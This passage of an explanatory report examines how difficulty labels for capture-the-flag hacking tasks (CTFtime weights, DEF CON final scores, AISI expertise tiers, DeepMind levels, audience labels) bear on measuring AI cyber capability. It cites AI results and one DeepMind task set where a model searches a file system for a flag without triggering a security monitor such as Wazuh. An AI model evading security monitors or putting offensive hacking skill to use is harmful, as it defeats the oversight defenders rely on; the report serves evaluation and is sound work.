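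Some of the comparisons are plainly wrong as statements about difficulty. ångstromCTF is mainly for high school students, yet its average weight is slightly above Real World CTF's. CSAW's organisers describe their final as harder than the qualifying round, but its average weight is lower. picoCTF has a weight of zero because its yearly contest lasts more than five days, and such events earn no rating points under the rules in CTFtime's *For organizers*. A weight of zero can therefore mean that CTFtime doesn't count an event, rather than that players thought little of it.

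### GPT-5 at three different weights

Palisade Research also treated weight as a sign of difficulty. Reworr and colleagues looked for live events with a high weight on CTFtime, and they call ASIS CTF Quals, which had a weight of 96.29, one of the hardest events of the year. They either pasted the challenges into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. GPT-5 did about equally well everywhere, and so did a human player who publishes solutions under the name jia.je:

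| Event (2025) | Weight | GPT-5's place | Teams behind GPT-5 | jia.je's place | Teams behind jia.je |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF Quals | 96.29 | 25th of 368 | 93% | 95th | 74% |
| corCTF | 82.00 | 49th of 474 | 90% | 119th | 75% |
| snakeCTF Quals | 36.65 | 43rd of 518 | 92% | 122nd | 76% |

The human places come from jia.je's *ASIS CTF Quals 2025* (2025) and *snakeCTF 2025 Quals* (2025), and from the corCTF scoreboard, where a team called "jiegec" appears to be the same player. The human percentages rise by only two points as the weight falls from 96 to 37. GPT-5's percentage was lowest at the event with the middle weight.

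The percentage of teams beaten compares a competitor with the other teams, so these figures don't prove that the three events were equally hard. If every ASIS challenge had been twice as hard, all the teams would have scored less, and GPT-5 might still have come 25th. The percentage should fall when the other teams are stronger, so the results instead test whether a higher weight means a stronger field. They give little support to that idea, but the percentage might have stayed level for several reasons even if the best teams at ASIS were much better.

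One reason is that the percentage depends on everyone who took part. At corCTF, 110 of the 474 teams scored only 1 or 2 points. Without them, GPT-5 would have finished ahead of about 87% of the field instead of 90%, a change as large as the difference between the three events. At ASIS, Reworr and colleagues counted only the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge. Among all 715 registered teams, GPT-5 would have beaten 97%. A well-known event may attract more of the best teams and also more people who try one challenge and leave.

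Effort varied as well. Reworr and colleagues describe snakeCTF as a test run on a low-stakes event, so the result there may understate what GPT-5 could do. Human teams also try harder at some events than at others. At ASIS, GPT-5 finished 25th, between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. The third-ranked team, The Flat Network Society, had won corCTF a week earlier. Its 24th place at ASIS is more likely to mean that few of its members played than that its skill had dropped, although the scoreboard doesn't record how many took part.

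Finally, GPT-5 solved only ten challenges across the three contests. A few solves are enough for a high place when most teams solve even fewer. According to *ASIS CTF Quals 2025 Writeup*, by a member of the team ARESx, that team solved 5 of the 24 tasks at ASIS and came 46th, ahead of seven-eighths of the field. At corCTF, GPT-5 reached roughly the top tenth with 19% of the winner's points. One more easy challenge, worth about 110 points, would have lifted it to 42nd place, ahead of 91% of teams, and one fewer would have dropped it to 56th, ahead of 88%. A single easy challenge could therefore account for most of the variation in the table.

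It is therefore true that GPT-5 beat 93% of teams at an event with a weight of 96.29, but that isn't enough to determine what GPT-5 could solve. That would require a list of the challenges it solved and evidence of how hard each one was, such as human solve times.

### Weight as a sign of a strong field

The best argument for using weights is that they influence which teams compete. Only ten results count towards a team's yearly rating, and each is multiplied by its event's weight. Winning an event with a weight of 25 brings at most 50 points, which adds little for a team near the top of the ranking. Scoring half the winner's points at an event with a weight of 100 brings slightly more. Ambitious teams therefore have good reason to save their best players for events with high weights.

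Although the ceiling makes a low weight hard to interpret, it makes a high weight more informative, because a Jeopardy event can't rise from its first edition to 90 without strong votes in several different years. The voters include members of the top 50 teams, so PlaidCTF's average of 89.26 over 15 events would be hard to explain if good teams thought its challenges were weak.

b01lers' results fit this argument only partly. The team won BuckeyeCTF, which had a weight of 50, and came 7th at corCTF with its weight of 82, as one would expect if corCTF had the stronger field. But it also came 26th at HeroCTF, which had a weight of 65. The team compared weights with its own rating gains and joked that the only consistent pattern was doing badly at events with weights of 20 and 100.

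Low weights are much poorer evidence of the opponents' strength than high ones. LakeCTF's 2025 qualifier had a weight of only 45, but r3kapig, which had come second at corCTF, finished 8th there, and FluxFingers, the team that organises the highly weighted Hack.lu CTF, came 4th. By contrast, BYUCTF offered beginner and intermediate challenges to 1,074 teams in May 2025. The winner's rating points on CTFtime imply a weight of 36.94, almost the same as snakeCTF's. A weight around 40 therefore doesn't show whether the opponents will be students in their first contest or some of the best teams in the world.

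AI has also changed what makes a field of competitors strong. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former member of the top team TheHackersCrew, argues that open scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. UMass CTF's *UMassCTF 2026* (2026) describes a contest with a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" division created in response to language models. Both had the same challenges, but only the regular division's results counted on CTFtime.

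## What does a result in an elite final such as DEF CON CTF say about difficulty?

A team's placing in the DEF CON CTF final shows how it did against some of the strongest teams in the world. It is poor evidence of how hard any single task was, because teams attack one another and their points depend on what their rivals do. The qualifying round consists mostly of separate challenges, so its organisers can count how many teams solved each one and publish them for others to try.

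### How DEF CON CTF works

The qualifier is an online Jeopardy contest. CTFtime lists the 2026 edition as open to any team and 48 hours long. The best teams go on to the final at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas in August. Twelve teams played in the 2025 final, according to SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), an account by a member of the team Friendly Maltese Citizens.

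A new group takes over the contest every few years. DEF CON lists the Order of the Overflow as organisers from 2018 to 2021 and the Nautilus Institute from 2022 to 2025. The Benevolent Bureau of Birds took over in 2026. The University of British Columbia (UBC, 2026) describes this group as more than 30 students and alumni of UBC and Carnegie Mellon who create the challenges for both rounds. They had won the previous four finals as Maple Mallard Magistrates, so the reigning champions stopped competing when they became organisers. Blue Water, which had come second three years in a row, won in 2026, according to Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the team. Blue Water could have moved up a place without any change in its skill or in the difficulty of the tasks.

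According to SRLabs, most of the final is an attack-defence game, with separate points for attack, for defence and for keeping services running. The final also has two smaller contests:

- **King of the Hill** ranks teams by the quality of their solutions. In one example, teams write the shortest piece of machine code that can read a flag, and the organisers ban more bytes each round.
- **LiveCTF** is a knockout tournament between single players. The organisers choose challenges that a top player should be able to solve in less than about an hour.

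In 2025 the game network was open for 16 hours over three days, but teams could prepare attacks and repairs overnight. Georgia Tech describes similar hours in 2026 and a new rule that let a team win back part of the points for a stolen flag by finding that flag in recorded network traffic.

### Why points in a final don't measure difficulty

Legitimate Business Syndicate's *final writeup* (2013) describes the simple scoring system used in the 2013 final. The game began with 50,000 flags, 2,500 for each team, and the total never changed. Stealing one of a team's secret tokens was worth 19 flags, split equally among the teams that stole it. An attack that only one team knew therefore earned that team 19 flags per token. Once all nineteen of the victim's rivals had the attack, each earned one flag per token, although the attack was just as hard to invent in both cases.

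Using an attack also revealed it to opponents. Legitimate Business Syndicate found that the teams with the most flags, which were the most rewarding targets, were also more likely to copy an attack and use it on others. Teams that attacked well but neglected their defences generally lost flags faster than they could win them back.

A service can become much easier during the game. Under the rules in Order of the Overflow's *dc ctf 2019 finals*, the organisers released a service's network traffic after several teams had exploited it heavily. Teams that had found nothing could then study other teams' attacks.

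In the 2025 service Jukebooox, which SRLabs describes in detail, teams that copied an attack faced a very different task from teams that wrote their own. Players uploaded songs to a virtual jukebox to attack the devices listening to it. The first stage required knowledge of audio modulation, and the Friendly Maltese Citizens didn't know enough about it to write an attack quickly. Like many other teams, they replayed one they had captured from a rival.

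In the second stage, certain sounds made a simulated hard disk fail. After sixteen write errors, the program freed memory that players could still make it use. The team spotted this flaw in the code but could not trigger it until they used a sound file captured from another team. They worked out the rest of the attack themselves. SRLabs' author wonders whether any team fully understood why the sound worked, or whether some had tried files until one did. A count of the teams that scored on Jukebooox would include both those that solved it and those that replayed someone else's solution.

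Overall scores also combine several abilities. Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* lists separate scores for attack, defence and King of the Hill. The team A0E beat HITCON in attack by 275 to 215 and in defence by 400 to 328. HITCON still finished ahead overall, by 726 to 712, because it scored 184 in King of the Hill to A0E's 37.

Points from different years do not share a scale, as the totals from Order of the Overflow, CTFtime and Georgia Tech show:

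| Final | Winner's points | Runner-up's points |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 940 | 914 |
| 2021 | 869 | 825 |
| 2024 | 5,943 | 5,090 |
| 2025 | 976,068 | 837,676 |
| 2026 | 578,103 | 454,797 |

The winning total in 2025 was 164 times the winning total in 2024, although the organisers and the top two teams were the same. Blue Water had 86% of the winner's points in both years.

Team size and stamina matter too. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Finals 2013 Rules* (2013) allowed eight people per team and no substitutes. By 2025, according to SRLabs, a team might have 30 or more players, some of them remote. Blue Water's 2026 roster combined members of six teams. Hume (2018), in *DEF CON 26 CTF Writeups*, recalls working two 20-hour days in a row at the 2018 final, then playing for another four hours. A large team can put someone on every service while others sleep. One 2025 finalist told Georgia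 Tech that attack-defence rewards a team's infrastructure and tools in a way that Jeopardy contests usually don't.

"Finals level" therefore mainly describes the competing teams. It also gives some information about the tasks, since organisers have little reason to write ones that a dozen top teams would all finish in minutes. SRLabs mentions one 3-megabyte program from the 2025 final that contained more than ten challenges and had been stripped of the names that help a reader follow the code. But the LiveCTF challenges in the same final were short enough for one expert to finish in an hour.

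### Solve counts and replays from the qualifier

The qualifier provides much better evidence than the final about the difficulty of individual tasks. Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2021 QUALS* links to an archived scoreboard with information on solves, and the group also released recordings of the network traffic and most of the challenges. Anyone can now try a released challenge and look up how many teams solved it during the contest.

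These solve counts are still for teams rather than individuals. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) reports that the Brazilian team pwn de queijo came 28th out of 686 with 20 solves and about 73 participants. If a team that size solved a challenge in five hours, one person might have worked on it for all five hours, or thirty people might have worked on it for part of a night.

Some challenges are also easier to attempt after a contest ends than others. In night-owl, players had a radio recording from a fictional classroom voting system. The Brazilian team failed to solve it during the contest because they expected the signal to contain student numbers and answers. Each tone actually stood for a character, and keeping only the lowercase letters and underscores revealed the flag. After another team published its solution, CloudLabs UFSCar wrote a script that recovers the flag from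 the original file. Anyone with that file can attempt the same task.

The other challenge, rfc1149a, depended on a live server. Players had to reconstruct an administrator's missing login cookie from photographs of paper strips printed with network data. The team did this during the contest, but when one member tried the same method just over a week later, none of the 34,800 possible cookies worked, perhaps because the administrator's session had expired. Someone who attempted rfc1149a then could have failed despite doing everything right.

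CTFtime gives the qualifier and the final separate weights. The qualifier's average weight was 79.70 in a 2024 listing, then fell to 69.44 in 2025 and 63.22 in 2026. The 2025 figure is almost the same as the 69 for DawgCTF, an introductory contest.

The final's weight has changed much more. The winner earns twice an event's weight in rating points, so the results on CTFtime imply weights of 95 in 2021, 35 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The same team won in 2024 and 2025 but earned 70 rating points the first time and 200 the second. A vote can at most double an attack-defence event's weight, which would have raised 35 only to 70, so CTFtime's administrators probably set the 2025 weight themselves.

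### AI systems in elite finals

An AI system solved several challenges at the 2025 DEF CON final, all in the LiveCTF tournament. Blue Water won the tournament in five matches, and SRLabs reports that the team's AI agent solved three of the challenges on its own. The human player started the agent at the beginning of each match and worked on the challenge at the same time. In one match he kept working after the agent had submitted the flag. SRLabs concluded from the video streams that the team was running about ten agents in parallel, all based on the AI software engineer Devin. Some players felt this bordered on cheating, but the rules allowed it.

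This result is easier to interpret than Blue Water's second place overall, which also depended on the work of dozens of people and on how well eleven other teams attacked and defended.

Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI helped greatly with two challenges at the 2025 final and little with the rest. In April 2026 it judged that AI could not solve most DEF CON challenges without human help. The organisers of the May 2026 qualifier allowed AI as long as people led the work, and the team pwn de queijo declared its approach as "HumanLedAi". When DEF CON announced the new organisers, it said it expected the previous year's "novelty" to become the norm, apparently referring to AI. Georgia Tech's account of the 2026 final doesn't mention AI, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to Blue Water's win.

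AI may also change which teams reach a final. *The CTF scene is dead* points out that teams have to get through an easier qualifier first, and AI agents may come to dominate that round.

At Codegate 2026, a major contest in South Korea, an AI system played in the final as a separate entrant. KAIST, a South Korean university, and the Codegate Security Forum built the system, and the organisers invited it to play outside the competition for prizes. 김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, reports these results:

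| Division | Human finalists | Length | AI system's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 20 teams | 24 hours | 18th |
| Junior (under 19) | 20 individuals | 12 hours | 2nd |

The AI system worked on the same problems as the human players, but its two ranks reflect different levels of competition. It placed 18th in the division whose 20 teams had come through a qualifying round with 3,333 participants, and 2nd among the juniors, where it faced teenagers competing alone. Someone who heard only one rank would form a very different opinion of the system depending on which it was, and neither rank shows which problems it solved.

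Its rank also changed during the contest. On the first day, *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (김, 2026) reported it in 7th place, with ranks changing constantly. One possible reason for its later fall is that the system solved the easier problems early and human teams then overtook it on harder ones, but confirming this would require solve times for each problem.

유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that strategies for combining several AI models decided who won Codegate. The 18th place therefore shows how one AI system working alone did against teams of people, at least some of whom also used AI.

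### Why CAIBench's 20–40% is not a solve rate

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, tested AI systems against each other in attack-defence games. They built ten vulnerable machines, ranging from very easy to very hard. Matches lasted 20 minutes, and each side had one AI agent to attack and another to defend. A side earned 100 points for an ordinary user's flag, 200 for the root flag and 13 for each round in which its service stayed up, and it lost points if the service failed.

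Sanz-Gómez and colleagues summarise the results as 20–40% success. That range matches the share of matches each model won:

| Model | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| alias1 (their own model) | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |

A win rate depends on the opponent. If two identical systems played each other and 45% of their matches ended in ties, each would win about 27.5%. If both then became ten times better at hacking, they would still be equally matched, and each could win at most half the time on average. On a Jeopardy benchmark, by contrast, every system could improve until it solved all the challenges.

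Comparing the percentage of challenges solved with the percentage of matches won leads to odd conclusions. GPT-5 solved 28% of the Jeopardy challenges that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues took from Cybench and won 40% of its attack-defence matches, which would make attack-defence seem easier. Yet they describe a substantial drop in performance when AI systems move to attack-defence, because they compare the 20–40% there with scores of about 70% on tests of security knowledge.

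Another part of the study compared complete agent programs using only Cowsay and Pingpong, both rated very easy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, won 20% of those matches, tied 50% and lost 30%. In a tie, both sides might have stolen the flags or neither might have, so the 20% win rate does not measure the share of very easy tasks it can solve.

Points for uptime make the scores even harder to interpret. If each round lasts a minute, the interval between CAIBench's checks, a side that keeps its service running for a whole match earns 260 points without attacking, compared with 300 for capturing both flags.

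### A final's task without opponents or a clock

Suppose an evaluator takes a service from a DEF CON final and gives it to one person or one AI system, with no opponents and no time limit. This is practical, since the organisers published the source code of most of the 2025 challenges. The service still contains the same flaw, but much of what made it hard or easy in Las Vegas has gone:

| Missing from the replay | Effect on the lone solver |
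|---|---|
| Rivals' attacks in the network traffic | Harder, because there is nothing to copy |
| Teammates with other skills | Harder |
| Rivals' repairs to the service | Easier, because the flaw stays open |
| The solver's own service to protect | Easier |
| The end of the contest | Easier, because a slow solution still counts |

Some tasks would be harder in a replay than in the original game, and others would be easier. In the second stage of Jukebooox, a lone solver would have to discover which sounds make the simulated disk fail. That could be harder than what the Friendly Maltese Citizens, who finished 8th, did during the game. A simple flaw that every team repaired within minutes would be far easier to exploit in a replay, because attackers in the original game had only those few minutes to use it.

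A solve in the replay shows that the solver can find and exploit the flaw in an unpatched copy of the service, and the evaluator can record how long it took. Other people can attempt the same copy under the same conditions, so the result is comparable with one from a Jeopardy challenge. The solve does not show that the solver could have placed well in the final, which also required teams to patch services, keep them running and react to rivals. The points that teams earned from the service in Las Vegas can't be used as the human benchmark, because some of those teams had copied the attack.

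King of the Hill tasks need a further change because no fixed result counts as solving them. In the contest for the shortest machine code, a 40-byte program might win one round and come last in another. To give the task to a lone solver, an evaluator has to set a limit, such as 40 bytes, and that limit largely determines how hard the new task is.

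## What do evaluators mean by apprentice, practitioner and expert tasks?

An evaluator that writes its own hacking tasks has no scoreboard to show how many people can solve them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks into four expertise tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The tiers describe how much skill and experience a human would need, independent of any competition's labels. They don't indicate how long a task takes, since a specialist with ten years' experience might finish an expert task in an hour.

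### AISI's four tiers

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives a range of experience for each tier. The last column shows how many tasks in each tier are among the 70, out of 96, that AISI uses to compare models over time.

| Tier | Who should be able to do the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
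| Apprentice | Someone with roughly 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI calls these tasks "narrow" because each tests a specific skill in a self-contained setup. Their categories are much the same as those in a Jeopardy contest. Even the lowest tier assumes some technical ability. Many data analysts can write code, whereas picoCTF created its first level for students with no programming experience. A technical non-expert task may be too hard for those students.

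AISI has described the apprentice tier in two ways. A list of milestones in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) equates the tier with less than one year of experience, whereas the July 2026 post puts it at one to three years. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which several AISI researchers co-wrote, had already defined apprentices as having one to three years of experience and practitioners as having three to ten. The shorter figure therefore looks more like loose wording in a summary than a redefinition.

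In its posts on the results, AISI doesn't say who assigns tasks to tiers, how many people rate each task or what happens when they disagree. The raters are probably experts, since AISI also relies on experts to estimate how long most of its tasks take. AISI doesn't report how people with two or five years' experience did on the same tasks, so readers can't check the boundaries between the tiers.

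The tiers refer to people because the main worry is what AI would allow those people to do. Goemans and colleagues, who use the same names for attackers, describe how an AI developer could argue that its system is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. The developer might have to show, for example, that the system does not make a technical non-expert as effective as an apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. One piece of evidence could be that the system scored no higher than an apprentice baseline on a set of CTF tasks. To make that argument, the developer needs to know what real apprentices score, which a tier label only predicts.

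*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same four names and ranges of experience, but applies them to requests that people type into AI systems. A request's level depends on the expertise in a full and correct response, regardless of who asked. Running an antivirus scan on a whole computer is non-expert level, and searching an organisation's cloud storage for files containing the word "password" is apprentice level. Neither request is a puzzle with a hidden flag, so success on "apprentice" requests would be poor evidence of success on "apprentice" CTF tasks.

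### What the scores by tier mean

The tiers became widely quoted because AI systems improved quickly. In late 2023, according to AISI, the best models succeeded at apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time. In 2025 they succeeded about 50% of the time, and AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert task. No model had completed one before April of that year. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

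An average of 50% could mean that a model solves half of the apprentice tasks every time and never solves the rest, or that it solves every task on half of its attempts. The first model would be dependable on certain tasks, while the second might eventually solve any of the tasks with enough attempts.

When a model first completed an expert task, the best models still failed about half of their attempts at apprentice tasks, so the success was a smaller step than it sounds. A person who can do work that takes ten years to learn should rarely fail at work that takes two, but AI systems have a different mix of strengths. A model can therefore solve tasks in one tier before it has mastered the tier below.

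The 50% and the 73% also come from different conditions. In the April 2026 evaluation, AISI let models use up to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt at a task in the two lower tiers, and up to 50 million in the two upper tiers. AISI later reported that raising such limits changes the difficulty of the tasks that AI agents can solve. A model's expert score under the higher limit may therefore look too good beside its apprentice score under the lower one.

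One task can change a score a lot when the score covers few tasks. If the expert tier has eight tasks, as in the July subset, a model that solves one more task every time scores 12.5 percentage points higher. AISI doesn't report how many expert tasks the 73% is based on.

These figures also don't show whether 73% is better than a human expert would do. On AISI's biology and chemistry questions, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% and 48%, so experts can evidently fail more than half of a test written at their own level. AISI gives no expert success rate for its hacking tasks, but the average expert could score far below 100%, since a web security specialist with ten years' experience might well fail an expert task in cryptography.

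AISI has since tested stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it described as one of the strongest it had tested on its cyber tasks. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, did about as well in all four tiers as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

By that time the tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, and concludes that some of the newest models were at the limit of what AISI's narrow tasks could measure. The expert tier has no upper end, so it doesn't distinguish a task for a good specialist from one that would need a government's resources. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders better access to AI, refers to an AISI scale from 0 to 6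 with two levels for nation states above expert, but AISI's published scores for single tasks stop at expert.

AISI now also relies on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI system must attack in many steps. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes AISI's hardest range so far. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in. This is much harder than solving a single expert task, but the result can't be added to the series of expert scores because it concerns a whole network.

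### Years of experience and hours of work

Years of experience indicate how much people need to learn before they start a task, and hours indicate how long the task takes them after that. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, similarly distinguish the time an attacker needs for a stage of an attack from the depth of specialised knowledge it requires. A cryptographer who has seen a similar weakness might break a cipher in an hour, while a beginner could still fail after a month. Checking thousands of files by hand may take a week but requires little training.

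In AISI's expert tier, the two figures are very far apart. Ten years of full-time work is about 18,000 hours, but according to AISI the longest task in the narrow set takes an expert 12 hours. AISI reported in May 2026 that only six tasks take eight hours or more, and in July it counted eight expert tasks. Unless it added long tasks in between, at least two of the expert tasks take an expert less than eight hours, possibly much less.

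The results for Mythos Preview also suggest that the hardest tasks are not always the longest. In April it failed about a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks. In May it solved every task of eight hours or more on every attempt, with a much smaller token limit, so its earlier failures may have been on shorter tasks. But AISI had received a newer and stronger version of the model by then, which could also explain the difference.

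A job can also be long without every part being hard. The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company network, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it, longer than for any of the narrow tasks. In a range with nine flags, AISI gave each flag its own difficulty level. By late 2025, models were increasingly able to get the easiest of the first three flags but seldom got the other two, a difference that a single level for the whole range would have hidden.

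AISI gives every narrow task both a tier and an estimate of how long it would take an expert, and it has timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks. It publishes the number of tasks in each tier and the length of the longest task, but not the times by tier, so readers can't tell how many hours of human work an AI system can replace when it "solves expert tasks". AISI has good reason to keep the details of high-risk tasks private, since they could be misused, but publishing a median time for each tier would hardly help an attacker.

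### Google DeepMind's four levels

Google DeepMind's levels describe the attack more than the attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work there, developed 50 new challenges with outside organisations and avoided existing public ones, which a model might have seen in its training data. They then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Level | Definition | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | A straightforward task to check that the model can follow simple orders | 2 of 2 |
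| Easy | A common flaw in a new but not particularly well-hidden place, which practitioners with limited experience should manage | 6 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as using multiple flaws together | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several different kinds of insight and a complicated implementation, which can challenge even experienced practitioners | 0 of 12 |

Rodriguez and colleagues based the levels on expert judgement and on calibration with the difficulty levels of public tasks. This gives the levels some connection to labels that outsiders know, but the public tasks aren't named in the definitions. Easy is based on how familiar and visible the flaw is, Medium on the number of steps, and Hard on the variety of ideas, so a challenge with one extremely subtle step doesn't clearly belong in any of them.

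"Solved" means that the model found the flag at least once. Across all challenges, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%), with only 30 commands allowed per attempt. The model is now far behind the best ones, so its low scores matter less than what we can learn from them about the levels.

One group of challenges shows how much the level can depend on the conditions. In each of them, the model had to search a large file system for a flag without setting off a security monitor:

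| Type of monitor | Could the model see how it worked? | Level | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that watches running programs | Yes | Easy | 50% |
| One that watches running programs | No | Medium | 5% |
| Wazuh, a security monitoring product | Yes | Medium | 10% |
| Wazuh | No | Hard | 10% |

The job is the same each time, but its difficulty ranges from Easy to Hard depending on the monitor and what the model knows about it. The last row also contradicts the same paper's total of 0 out of 12 for Hard challenges. If the row is right, the model succeeded at the Hard version as often as at one of the Medium versions and twice as often as at the other.

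Another Medium challenge was easier for the model than any of the Easy ones that Rodriguez and colleagues list individually. It involved path traversal, which means getting a web server to return files from outside its public folder. The model succeeded in 66% of its attempts, compared with 40–50% for the listed Easy challenges. The Medium label may still be right for humans, since the levels were meant to reflect human skill, but a model's success at Medium challenges is little evidence of which Easy ones it can do.

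### The same words on different scales

In AISI's evaluations of AI systems, "apprentice" is the second of four tiers and covers tasks that AISI expects to require one to three years of experience in the field. On EC-Council's platform, Apprentice is the lowest of four levels and means Very Easy. EC-Council's *Challenge Difficulty Levels* lists Journeyman (Easy), Master (Medium) and Grandmaster above it, and does not tie any level to a number of years.

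EC-Council also gives points for individual questions within a challenge. A player can therefore earn points from a Grandmaster challenge without finishing it.

The DeepMind paper uses "practitioner" in two senses. In its definitions of the levels, a practitioner is anyone who works in security, and even practitioners with limited experience should be able to solve Easy challenges. When Rodriguez and colleagues discuss the results, however, they equate Easy with apprentice skills, and Medium and Hard with practitioner or expert skills. Here a practitioner ranks above an apprentice, as at AISI. OpenAI's high-school, collegiate and professional groups refer instead to a competition's audience.

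AISI, EC-Council and DeepMind all use four difficulty levels, but the levels do not all correspond in order. Matching them that way would pair DeepMind's Strawman challenges, which only check whether a model can follow simple instructions, with AISI's technical non-expert tasks. It would also pair Medium with practitioner and Hard with expert, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues match Medium and Hard jointly with practitioner and expert.

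### Placing a Hack The Box "Hard" task in an AISI tier

An outsider could guess, but not check, that a Hard machine on Hack The Box belongs in AISI's practitioner tier. A data analyst with little security knowledge is unlikely to exploit the chain of flaws on such a machine, which rules out the lowest tier. Choosing among the other three tiers requires estimating how many years people need to learn such attacks, and Hack The Box's criteria don't include years.

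DeepMind's difficulty levels are not much use for telling the tiers apart, because they can put Easy and Hard machines in the same tier. The levels describe attacks, and Rodriguez and colleagues give their rough equivalents in expertise. A Hard machine requires an attacker to exploit several flaws in sequence, so it fits DeepMind's definition of Medium, which would put it in the practitioner or expert tier. But Networked, which Hack The Box rates Easy, requires an attacker to exploit three flaws in sequence, so it fits that definition too. If each flaw is considered separately, Networked might instead count as Easy on DeepMind's scale, and therefore as apprentice work.

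The answer also depends on whether the task is a machine or a challenge, because Hack The Box uses the label Hard for both. A challenge concentrates on one technique, like AISI's narrow tasks, whereas a machine is more like a small cyber range. A Hard challenge is therefore easier to compare with AISI's narrow tasks, but its label is still Hack The Box's judgement of difficulty rather than career level.

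Hack The Box could ask people who solve its Hard tasks how long they have worked in security. This would be better than guessing, but years of work are only a rough measure of skill. An enthusiast might solve a hundred machines in two years, while someone who has written security policies for ten years may never have broken into one. The survey would also leave out everyone who tried and failed, as Hack The Box's difficulty votes do, so it would not show how likely a person with five years' experience is to succeed.

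More directly, AISI's raters could assign tiers to some retired Hack The Box machines and challenges. AISI could also publish a few harmless tasks from each tier as examples for comparison. It has already released Inspect Cyber, a framework for building and running this kind of evaluation. Outsiders can use it to test an AI system on a Hack The Box challenge, but they would still have to choose the tier themselves.

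## Can labels be matched by the audience a competition was made for?

The most common way to compare tasks from different CTFs is by the audience each competition was made for. picoCTF challenges then count as high-school level, those from CSAW (New York University's student competition) as university level, and those from contests such as SekaiCTF as professional level. This works for rough comparisons between a large set of school tasks and a large set of harder ones, but not for single tasks, because every competition includes some that are much easier or harder than its audience suggests. There is also little evidence that the tasks AI evaluators call professional are harder than the ones they call collegiate.

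### Where the three levels came from

In May 2024, AISI published *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which describes tests of five AI models. The tests included 83 picoCTF challenges "aimed at high school students" and 12 CSAW challenges "aimed at university students". Each model had three attempts at each challenge, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The best models solved more than half of the picoCTF challenges. On the CSAW challenges, the models sometimes reverse engineered a file but made no progress in any other category.

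"Aimed at" describes what the organisers intended, but AISI wrote in its summary that the models struggled with "university-level problems", which is a claim about difficulty. That claim rests on only twelve tasks, so a single solve changes the score by 8 percentage points. AISI also gave the models extra software for the harder challenges, so the scores may understate the gap between the two sets.

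*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between high-school, university and professional competitions, a distinction it credits to AISI and OpenAI, and describes its own 40 tasks as professional-level. Two earlier benchmarks cover the lower levels. InterCode-CTF (Yang and colleagues, 2023) consists entirely of challenges from picoCTF, a high-school competition, and NYU CTF Bench consists entirely of challenges from CSAW, a university competition.

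The Cybench tasks come from Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse 2024, the 2022 and 2023 editions of SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF 2023 and a contest run by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team. Zhang and colleagues list the target audience of each as "Professional". But HKCERT calls its contest the Hong Kong Cyber Security New Generation Capture the Flag Challenge, which suggests it also wanted to attract younger people.

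One comparison in the Cybench paper casts doubt on the assumption that professional tasks are harder than university ones. Zhang and colleagues judge that Cell, which has the highest difficulty rating in NYU CTF Bench, is comparable in difficulty to RPGO, a GlacierCTF task that the first team solved in 45 minutes. Eighteen of the 40 Cybench tasks have a shorter first solve time than RPGO. If they are right, a hard university task can be harder than nearly half of the professional tasks in Cybench.

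"High-school level" is just as broad. Zhang and colleagues note that the InterCode-CTF tasks took the benchmark's authors an average of 3.5 minutes to solve. But picoCTF has also included challenges as hard as ROP 1, which only 5% of teams solved. A high score on InterCode-CTF therefore doesn't show that a model could solve the hardest picoCTF challenges.

Results can also differ greatly between two editions of one competition. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude 3 beat the median human score on tasks from CSAW's 2022 final but scored zero on those from 2023, though both sets were for university students. This is probably because the model's training data, which ended before the 2023 final, included solutions to the older tasks. AISI tried to rule out this problem by writing ten private challenges, and the models it tested did about as well on these as on the public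 ones.

### OpenAI's results for the three groups

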